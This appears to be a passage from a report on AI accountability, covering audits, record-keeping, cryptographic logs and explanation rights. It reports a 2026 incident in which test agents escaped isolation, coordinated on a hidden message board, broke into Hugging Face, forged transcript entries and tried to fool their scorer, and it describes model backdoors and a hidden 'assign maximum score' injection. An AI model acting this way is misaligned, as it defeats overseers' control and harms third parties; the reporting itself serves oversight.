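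A safety case can still rest on evidence that does not carry over to real use. In another project that Farrell and colleagues describe, engineers tested a robot for grabbing space debris, and some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware. Farrell and colleagues call the problem of assuring autonomous systems "unresolved". Assurance is especially hard for AI agents, because a safety case needs a stated use and environment, and people use the same agent for many different tasks. A retailer could write a safety case for an agent that only pays refunds of up to €200, but the agent's developer would find it much harder to write one that covers every customer's use of the agent.

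### How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor may be limited to submitting cases and seeing the results, or may also be able to examine the model's internals or the organisation behind it.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What may stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Measure error rates and compare cases that differ in one respect | Why the results differ, rare triggers, and whether real customers get the same version |
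| Model internals | Search for failures more efficiently, look for hidden concepts, and compare the model with the one in use | How staff use the output and what managers knew about its faults |
| The organisation | Read training records, complaints and internal messages, and interview staff | Anything nobody recorded, and whether the records are true |

Queries are enough to show some kinds of unfairness. If an auditor submits a thousand pairs of refund claims that differ only in the customer's name, and the agent refuses far more of those with foreign names, the agent is treating customers unfairly, whatever the cause. But queries can miss a deliberate fault, or backdoor, as Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022). A developer can make a model check each input for a secret digital signature and change its answer when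 it finds one. Assuming that standard cryptography is secure, nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so an auditor could submit cases for years without triggering the fault. The paper also shows that, for some kinds of model, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who can inspect the whole model.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (2024) that auditors should have access to a system's internals and to information about how the developer built and tested it. Volkswagen's emissions fraud supports this. Researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on the road and found that the cars polluted more there than in laboratory tests. They had not seen the software and could not tell why, and Volkswagen offered regulators other explanations for over a year. It admitted to the cheating software only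 when American regulators threatened not to certify its next models.

Financial supervisors already examine the organisation as well as the software. Mondaq summarises a toolkit from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, which suggests asking whether a person would detect and fix a problem before it caused harm, and whether the firm has the knowledge and resources to test and monitor its system. These questions are particularly useful for generative AI, which IOSCO describes as difficult to predict, explain and test. But a firm may be unable to answer them. Reed and colleagues point out that companies in the AI supply chain often don't share what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when their products are combined. An auditor with full access to the firm may therefore also need access to its suppliers.

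### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the best-studied attempt to make companies audit their algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

The audit calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, their rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but does not set a minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves much to the auditor,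 including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, about four months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

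The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have put the report where nobody could find it. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each largely decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said it did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

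The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fell below that level. Some also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit, since plaintiffs could use a bad ratio against them in a discrimination lawsuit, which costs far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day. The reports also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, which mostly affected Indigenous groups.

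More reports appeared later, but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), who collected every report they could find for *Auditing the Audits*, had only 44 by early November 2024.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. The department had checked the audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The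 department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Local Law 144 made some evidence public that would otherwise have stayed private, but the sample was biased, and the department responsible for judging the evidence barely did so. City & State (2026) reports that the comptroller's office has since also criticised the city over its own use of AI, because it relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use.

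### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Critics worry that audits and safety cases turn into paperwork. Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. A 2009 official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work anyway. According to Haddon-Cave, many of those involved treated the safety case as a formality because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe.

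Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published as "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent.

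The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI agent, because there may be no agreed correct answer to check the judgement against.

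Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays them. A city that wanted to apply the lesson from Gujarat could assign auditors itself, pay them from a levy on employers, and recheck a sample of their work. It could also require auditors to send every report to a public register, so employers could not hide unfavorable ones.

Auditors also need access to the software. Most employers rent their hiring tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employers nor their auditors typically have the vendor's training data or internal systems. Canada uses its purchasing power to secure access. When a department uses proprietary software for automated decisions, it must ensure that the government keeps the right to test the software for investigations and court cases, and to let outside experts review it. The rules also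 include safeguards against unauthorised disclosure to protect vendors' legitimate secrets, which seems better than denying access.

### Audits of frontier developers

These problems are more serious for the most capable AI models, because few people outside the companies that build them have the skills or computing power to test them independently. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

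Two California bills take different approaches to outside checks on AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would get a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report auditors' misconduct.

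The White House has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment but face no penalty under it.

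Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could see much that a visiting auditor would miss, such as failed tests and disputes between staff, but they might also come to depend on the company's goodwill. Their independence would be more convincing if someone other than the company chose and paid them, and if they could publish their findings or alert a regulator without the company's permission.

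OpenAI also proposed in September 2026 that developers make a safety case before a training run begins. The check would then come when little would be lost by stopping, and before a model exists that could do damage during training. Since nobody could test the model yet, the safety case would have to rely on results from earlier models and on barriers, such as isolation from the internet, that should hold even if the new model is unexpectedly capable. Evidence from earlier models can go out of date quickly. For example, a developer that had relied on reading GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought would have had to reconsider that part of its safety case for GPT-6 Astra, which often wrote down much less of its reasoning.

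## What must be recorded for a system's actions to be reconstructed?

If a system breaks its limits despite a good safety case, investigators have to reconstruct what it did from whatever records people kept. The retailer might take a month to notice that its agent was refusing claims that lacked photographs. By then the developer could have replaced the model, and someone at the retailer could have rewritten the agent's instructions.

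### One refusal, written down

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, take their approach to records from English administrative law. Judges there mostly ask whether an official followed a proper process, and seldom whether the decision was right. A court can therefore review a decision without knowing what went on in the official's head, and Cobbe and colleagues think that people could often review software in the same way. For one action by the refund agent, a useful record might look like this:

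| Item | Example | What an investigator can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The customer's message and the order details, exactly as the agent received them | Whether the agent had the right facts |
| Version | The model's release, version 14 of the agent's standing instructions, and the refund policy then in force | Whether something changed just before the refusals began |
| Instruction | "Settle this complaint under the refund policy" | What someone asked the agent to do |
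| Authority | Permission from the head of customer service to decline claims or pay up to €200 | Whether the agent stayed within its limits, and who set them |
| Tool call | A command to the claims system to decline claim 5512 for lack of a photograph | What the agent did, whatever it told the customer |
| Result | The claims system closed the claim and sent an email | Whether the action took effect |
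| Human intervention | None, because no clerk opened the case | Whether anyone was in a position to stop it |

Each item also needs a timestamp. In the retailer's case, the version record would probably explain the refusals. If they began on the day version 14 replaced version 13, staff could compare the two texts and might find a new sentence about "adequate proof". They could then run the refused claims through version 13, provided the developer still offered the same model. Neither step requires knowing how the model works. The retailer could also log the agent's chain of thought, but only as a clue, since it may not faithfully explain the agent's decisions.

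Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what people and software actually do, because this often differs from what the manual prescribes. If the manual requires a clerk to review every refused refund above €100, the log should show which clerk opened which case. They also warn of "unwitting opacity", which arises when people don't record something because they don't realize it matters. For example, people might not think to keep an email in which a manager asks for fewer refunds, even though it might explain more than the agent's entire log.

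### Legal duties to keep records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, let the developer monitor the system after selling it, and let the deployer monitor it in operation. The Act doesn't specify a log format, and it lists required contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

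Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short compared with the roughly three years the Australian government took to stop relying on Robodebt's averaging method, so six months of logs would have covered little of the scheme. Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, these duties apply to the listed uses only from December 2027. Two technical standards that companies could use to comply, the European prEN 18229-1 and the international ISO/IEC DIS 24970, were still drafts in April 2026.

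Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has needed an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and similar data from about the last five seconds before a crash. These data don't show whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, therefore requires another recorder, which records when the system switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over, and when the driver overrode it.

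Neither device would record enough to show why a car's software misinterpreted the road. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board had the car's full logs, which showed that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or some other object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. A crash recorder would have shown only that the car failed to slow down in time.

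Even good records are of little use to regulators who don't receive them. In 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise had video of this, but its first report to federal regulators left out the dragging. It later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine.

### Exposing changes to a log

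Whoever runs a log can usually edit it. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives the same one. Each entry's digest covers both the new record and the previous digest:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

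Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two texts end to end. Each digest depends on the one before, so changing an old record changes its digest and every later one.

A toy function makes this easy to check by hand. Multiply the previous digest by 3, add the refund in euros, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Suppose the chain starts from 5, and someone later changes the first refund from €80 to €20:

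| Entry | Original refund | Digest | Refund after the edit | Digest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €80 | 95 | €20 | 35 |
| 2 | €45 | 39 | €45 | 53 |
| 3 | €120 | 43 | €120 | 85 |

If the retailer had sent the regulator the last digest, 43, on the day it was made, the regulator could recalculate the chain, get 85, and know that somebody had altered the log. The toy function has only 97 possible digests, so a cheat could easily find a combination of refunds that still ended in 43. The widely used SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible digests.

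The outside copy is essential, because a retailer that controlled the whole chain could change a record and recalculate everything after it. The Help Net Security article, written by someone who is building a logging tool of this kind, recommends signing each entry with a key that the agent does not hold and storing the entry where the agent cannot reach it. This protects the log from the agent, but an employer who holds the key could still alter it.

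A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Finding one requires comparing the log with a separate record. If the bank paid 412 refunds and the log contains 409, three are missing. Missing refusals are harder to find because no money moves, though the retailer could compare the log with its incoming emails.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

The retailer may have a good reason to hide its refund rule, since fraudsters could exploit it. But customers would then have to trust that the retailer applied the same rule to all of them. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way around this in "Accountable Algorithms" (2017), and it works as follows:

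1. Before any claims arrive, the retailer takes its rule f, attaches a long random number r, and publishes the digest c = H(f ‖ r). This is a *commitment*. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing rules and testing whether they match, and the retailer cannot later produce a different rule that fits c.
2. When a customer submits a claim x, the retailer applies the rule and gets the decision y = f(x).
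3. The retailer gives the customer y together with a *zero-knowledge proof*. This convinces the customer that the retailer has an f and an r for which both c = H(f ‖ r) and y = f(x) are true, without revealing either.

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that something is true of a rule while keeping the rule secret. As an analogy, suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So if she is right 20 times, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour. Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics to do something similar for each step of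 a calculation.

All customers check their proofs against the same c, so the retailer cannot apply a harsher rule to one of them or change the rule after a complaint. A regulator could also order the retailer to hand over f and r in private, then use c to confirm that f was the rule the retailer had used.

Such proofs don't make the rule fair or sensible. The retailer could commit to refusing everyone with a foreign name and prove that each refusal followed the rule. Every unlawful debt that Robodebt calculated by dividing annual income by 26 would also have had a valid proof. Kroll and colleagues discuss the lottery through which the United States awards some immigrant visas. In 2011 the State Department cancelled the results for about 22,000 winners because a programming error had made the lottery select mostly people who applied in the first two days. If officials had committed to that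 program, they could have proved that they followed it exactly.

Kroll and colleagues also suggest proving that a rule has a desired property, such as never using an applicant's race. But someone must first define the property precisely, and a rule that ignores race could still use a postcode that closely tracks it. The proof also doesn't show that the input was correct. If a clerk overlooked the customer's photograph, the retailer could still prove that it had correctly applied its rule to a claim with no photograph.

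For large language models, zero-knowledge proofs still take far too much computation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes *remote attestation*, a substitute that needs less computation, for agencies that use a model to help score research proposals. The model runs in a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's operator cannot read. At the start, the processor calculates a digest of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The signed report includes a new number chosen by the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old report. An auditor can check that the digest matches the approved model and scoring rules.

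The agency would keep a signed, timestamped bundle for each proposal, containing the scores, along with digests of the original file, the text the model received, and the model and rules. The text may differ from the original file because the software removes hidden content. Applicants can hide instructions to the model in a document, such as "assign maximum score" in white letters. The software also records suspicious passages, so an applicant who appeals can find out whether it removed something legitimate.

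Bicakci claims only that attestation shows which model and rules processed which input, and that nobody changed the output afterwards. The auditor also has to trust the chip's security and its manufacturer. In 2018, researchers extracted signing keys from an earlier Intel technology of this kind.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's incident report gives this sequence of events:

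| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a message board in the hacking tests, and the on-call team advises that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over the internal software store that hosts the board, and shut it down |
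| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A separate alert leads OpenAI back to the hacking tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

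OpenAI thus learned of its agents' role a week after the attack had ended, and detection, one step in the control loop described earlier, took longer than the attack itself. OpenAI made the connection when it compared records with Hugging Face. Login credentials in files the agents had left behind matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

Much of the evidence had existed for weeks, and better logging would not have made OpenAI act on it. The company admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents had not grasped the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this more bluntly as a failure to act on several warnings.

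The records were much more useful after the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They used 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning to work out that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

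To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. This is the same kind of check as comparing the refund log with the bank's payments, and it was possible only because the board and the transcripts were separate records.

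The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to do a lot of work to estimate them. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They could not question or rerun the main model because OpenAI had made it inaccessible after the incident.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents wrongly expected the test's automated scorer to read them, and some tried to make cheating look legitimate. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, the log showed one command when the agent had run another. A hash chain would have preserved these false entries. Wijk and colleagues found forgeries that were small, obvious trials, but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, so the two reports may concern different logs. By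 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained control of the system that held it, so they may also have deleted messages.

Even the agents' motive is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report also describes them as searching for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, and if they were right, there was no genuine solution to steal. OpenAI's figures fit this reading. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

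OpenAI also set the scope and dates of the outsiders' investigation and could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour had developed in training. OpenAI did examine the training, and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and sometimes earned rewards for it. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. Developers would then have to keep records of training as well as of what the finished model did.

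### What records cost

Storing records is often easy, but reading them takes time. If the retailer's agent handles 50,000 claims a day and each record takes 20 kilobytes, a day's log is one gigabyte, which fits easily on a phone. A clerk who spent a minute on each record would need 104 eight-hour days to read it. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can hide what matters as effectively as too little. They recommend first deciding who is likely to demand an account, then recording what they would need.

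The Hugging Face transcripts were far too long for three people to read, often millions of tokens each. The investigators therefore used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. It produced over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. One summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

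Records also threaten privacy. A complaint about a kettle may include a photograph of someone's kitchen or mention an injury, and a thief or the police might want the log for other reasons. EU rules forbid a car's crash recorder from storing anything that identifies the car or its owner. If customers' messages are part of a hash chain, deleting one breaks the chain. The retailer can avoid this by keeping the messages elsewhere and putting into the chain only a digest computed from each message and a random number. It can then delete a message and its random number without breaking the chain, although nobody can check that message any more.

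Finally, keeping records of work changes how it is done. *Accountability Capture* builds on Philip Agre's theory from the 1990s that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Organisations may then overlook what the computers cannot track. If the retailer's log has a field for "photograph supplied" but none for how convincingly the customer described the damage, managers will find it easier to judge the agent by photographs. People also adapt to what is measured. After some employers began counting office visits, employees started swiping in and leaving, and Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours.

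In the paper's survey of 100 people who worked with or managed algorithmic systems, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the change positive, for instance because staff became more careful. But 47 said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 said employees had resisted or evaded the record-keeping. The respondents were recruited online and most had no more than five years' experience, so these figures are only a rough guide. One respondent described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their targets before an audit and changed it back afterwards. A hash chain that covered every edit would have recorded both changes.

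## Who is owed an explanation, and who pays when there is none?

A customer can't open the retailer's log to see why the refund agent declined her claim, so she needs a legal right to an explanation. To get compensation for harm, she usually has to prove how the harm came about, which is difficult if nobody can or will explain what the system did. Lawmakers can make companies explain their systems, or they can change liability law so that victims need less of an explanation.

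### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make one if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

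A refused refund on a kettle is probably too minor for Article 22 of the GDPR. The regulation does give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. But credit often involves two companies, one that calculates a score and another that decides whether to lend, so each can claim that the other owes the explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German case usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it used and how much each one counted. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she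 went to court.

The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally would not have the information. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains. It left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

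The CJEU's ruling on credit scores puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score works. The same reasoning might apply to firms that score tenants or job applicants for others, but the court didn't rule on those. It also didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank that rejects nearly everyone below a threshold clearly relies on the score enough, but a bank that rejects half of them may not.

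### What a company has to explain

Lawyers disagreed for years about what "meaningful information" required. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of an individual decision in its non-binding preamble, but not in Article 22. Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that companies only had to describe how a system worked in general. Williams and colleagues found what looked like the same reading in a definition of transparency by technology lawyers.

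The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) rejected that reading. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, and the dispute reached the CJEU.

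An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should get the data about her, the formula, and her value for each factor. The expert also thought she should see a year of other people's scores so that she could check the agency's account. The CJEU held instead that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from this duty.

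The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in their data would have changed the result. In the earlier loan example, the lender could set the applicant's debt to zero, run the model again and tell her whether she would then pass, which the attribution did not show.

The lender could do something similar with a language model by running it repeatedly. Suppose the model approves her application in 4 of 20 runs, but in 17 of 20 when her debt is lower. This shows that debt mattered, even though nobody knows how the model weighed it. The model's own written reasons might not satisfy the words "actually applied", since they may not reflect how it reached its decision. Rerunning the model also has limits, because the lender chooses which changes to report, and a true statement about debt could distract the applicant from a much larger effect of her postcode.

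Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from telling CK more. The CJEU held that a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, which the CJEU ruled was contrary to EU law. The compromise is sensible because the authority can check the company's account without publishing its formula. But it relies on the authority having the skill and time, and CK was still trying to enforce her 2019 judgment more than five years later.

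EU governments want to make it easier for companies to refuse some requests for personal data. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position they agreed in October 2026 would let a company treat a request as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", for instance when someone sends many similar requests solely to harm the company. CK's request would presumably not count as excessive. The change is not yet law, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed their own position.

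### Explanations when a human signs

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that software makes alone, so an employer could avoid it by having a manager genuinely consider each recommendation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, whether or not they use software. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 with a law on automated decisions that is due to take effect in January 2027.

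| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Those that software makes alone, including scores on which others rely strongly | An explanation of how the company actually used their data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on most listed high-risk systems, if they significantly affect the person and the person considers their health, safety or rights harmed | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
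| US credit law | Refusals of credit and some other unfavourable credit decisions | The specific main reasons |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Unfavourable decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit in which software played a substantial part | A plain account of the decision and the software's role, with a chance to correct data and request human review |

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It is unlikely to help anyone before the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

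The American credit rules are less ambitious but more concrete. A lender must normally notify a rejected applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or explain how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, warned lenders that they had to give specific reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify any. A lender that couldn't do so would have to change its model or its method of explaining it.

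A refusal notice might cite "excessive obligations in relation to income", so the applicant knows to check the debts on her record. She doesn't learn how much debt would be acceptable, and two explanation methods may give different main reasons for the same refusal. These notices are most useful for finding wrong data, and less useful for challenging a model that treats applicants unfairly even when their data is correct.

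### Loomis and the Houston teachers

When a public body makes the decision, the person affected may also have a constitutional right to a fair procedure. Two American courts reached different conclusions about what that right requires when a company keeps its scoring method secret.

Eric Loomis was arrested in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company would not reveal how it weighed his answers. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the information that went into the score and the judge had other grounds for the sentence.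 The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to let them determine a sentence, and it required written warnings about their limits, including the secrecy of the method.

The Houston school district scored teachers with a secret statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers rated ineffective. The teachers' union sued, and its expert could not reproduce the scores even with some access to the software. The district itself did not check the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the claim of unfair procedure go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

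A Houston teacher could lose her job over a bad score, whereas Loomis's judge could reject the COMPAS score. But a judge who sees a warning on a risk score still cannot know how much to discount it. Loomis could confirm that the form recorded his past correctly, but not that the formula treated it sensibly. The Wisconsin court could have reduced this problem by examining the formula in private, as the CJEU now expects courts and authorities to do with trade secrets.

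The Houston judge let SAS keep its method secret. He reasoned that if a secret score makes a public procedure unfair, the authority should stop using the score that way. This makes comprehensibility a condition of using software for certain public decisions, without imposing it on every system the company sells. But the case settled before trial, so it has less authority as a precedent than *Loomis*.

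### Negligence and the unexpected error

None of these rights compensates someone injured by a machine. To get compensation, the victim usually sues for negligence and must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. The harm must also have been *foreseeable*, because people need to guard only against risks that a reasonable person in their position would have anticipated.

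The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for reasonable care as a formula in 1947. Someone is negligent if they omit a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

A hypothetical robot lawnmower recognises obstacles with a neural network. Ines falls asleep on a friend's lawn under a patterned blanket, and the mower drives over her foot, causing €40,000 in damages. A contact sensor that would have stopped the blades costs €5 per mower. If one mower in 4,000 would injure someone this way, the expected loss is €10 per mower, and leaving out the sensor was negligent. If the risk is one in 40,000, the expected loss is €1, and the maker acted reasonably. If nobody could have predicted that the network would mistake blankets for grass, the maker can argue that it had no reason to assume even the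 lower risk.

In "Negligence and AI's Human Users" (2020), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued that this is a general problem for people who rely on AI. A doctor may know that a diagnostic tool misreads 2 percent of scans without being able to tell which ones. Reed and colleagues summarise Selbst as proposing that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. They warn that it may become increasingly unworkable to hold people responsible on the assumption that they can foresee and control AI risks.

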